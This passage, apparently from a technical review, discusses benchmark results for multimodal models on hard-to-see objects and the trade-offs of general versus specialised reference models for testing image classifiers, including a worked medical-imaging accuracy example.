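| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.35 | 64.65 | 68.70 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66 | 72.37 | 58.49 |

A model that knew the answers to 30% of yes/no questions and guessed the rest would average 65% accuracy. Lin and colleagues write that all models become less accurate from ordinary objects to the simpler set, and again from the simpler set to the hard set, but in their results Qwen2.5-VL is more accurate on the hard set than on the simpler one.

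Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. It raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set from 63.5% to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary objects from 92.0% to 78.1%.

These results show that multimodal models share many of CLIP's difficulties, which matters if a tester wants to combine them in a vote. When Lin and colleagues selected the everyday photographs with two other image–text models instead of CLIP and BLIP-2, GPT-4o's accuracy changed by only about two points. But all four selecting models learned to match images with text, so they may have similar weaknesses.

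The images may not be out-of-distribution in the usual sense, because the definition includes objects that are present but unimportant to the scene, such as a cup on a distant table, and these are common on the web. A model may miss them because they are small or because captions rarely mention them. The main comparison also has no human baseline, so we can't tell how many of these objects people would miss at a glance. Although Lin and colleagues published the benchmark in 2026, the models are from the GPT-4o generation, so the results provide little evidence about newer ones.

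If the reference model misses a distant cup, it matters little for testing a classifier that names the main object in a photograph, but a similar miss would be serious for a driving system. On driving scenes from one of the datasets, Llama-3.2-Vision answered only 58.9% of the hard questions correctly.

### Medical and other specialised images

Nearly all of this evidence concerns animals, vehicles and household objects. In Radford and colleagues' tests, CLIP performed poorly on tumours and satellite images. If Fang and colleagues are right that robustness comes from the variety of the training images, there is little reason to expect a general model to be robust on kinds of image that were rare in its training data.

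Zhang and colleagues suggest using domain-specific reference models for fields such as medical imaging. A model trained on many hospitals' scans should be more accurate on such scans than CLIP, but it could lose some of the qualities that make a foundation model useful as a reference.

Fine-tuning tends to reduce effective robustness. Fang and colleagues cite work that found an almost steady decline as fine-tuning proceeds. A general model adapted to chest X-rays may therefore become more accurate on familiar scans but lose much of its advantage on scans from a new machine.

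A specialised reference may also share more errors with the classifier it is used to test. Medical images are harder to collect than web photographs, so both models may have been trained on the same few public datasets.

In medicine, accuracy is the natural standard for judging a reference model on unaltered scans, because a biopsy can often establish whether a scan shows a tumour, independently of what any doctor or model sees in it. A tester could compare a general and a specialised reference model on 500 scans with confirmed diagnoses. Suppose both are right on 375 scans, only the specialised model on 75, only the general model on 25, and neither on 25. The specialised model is then ten percentage points more accurate, with a standard error of about two points. The general model could still be the better judge if it repeats fewer of the classifier's mistakes, which the tester could measure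 on the same scans.
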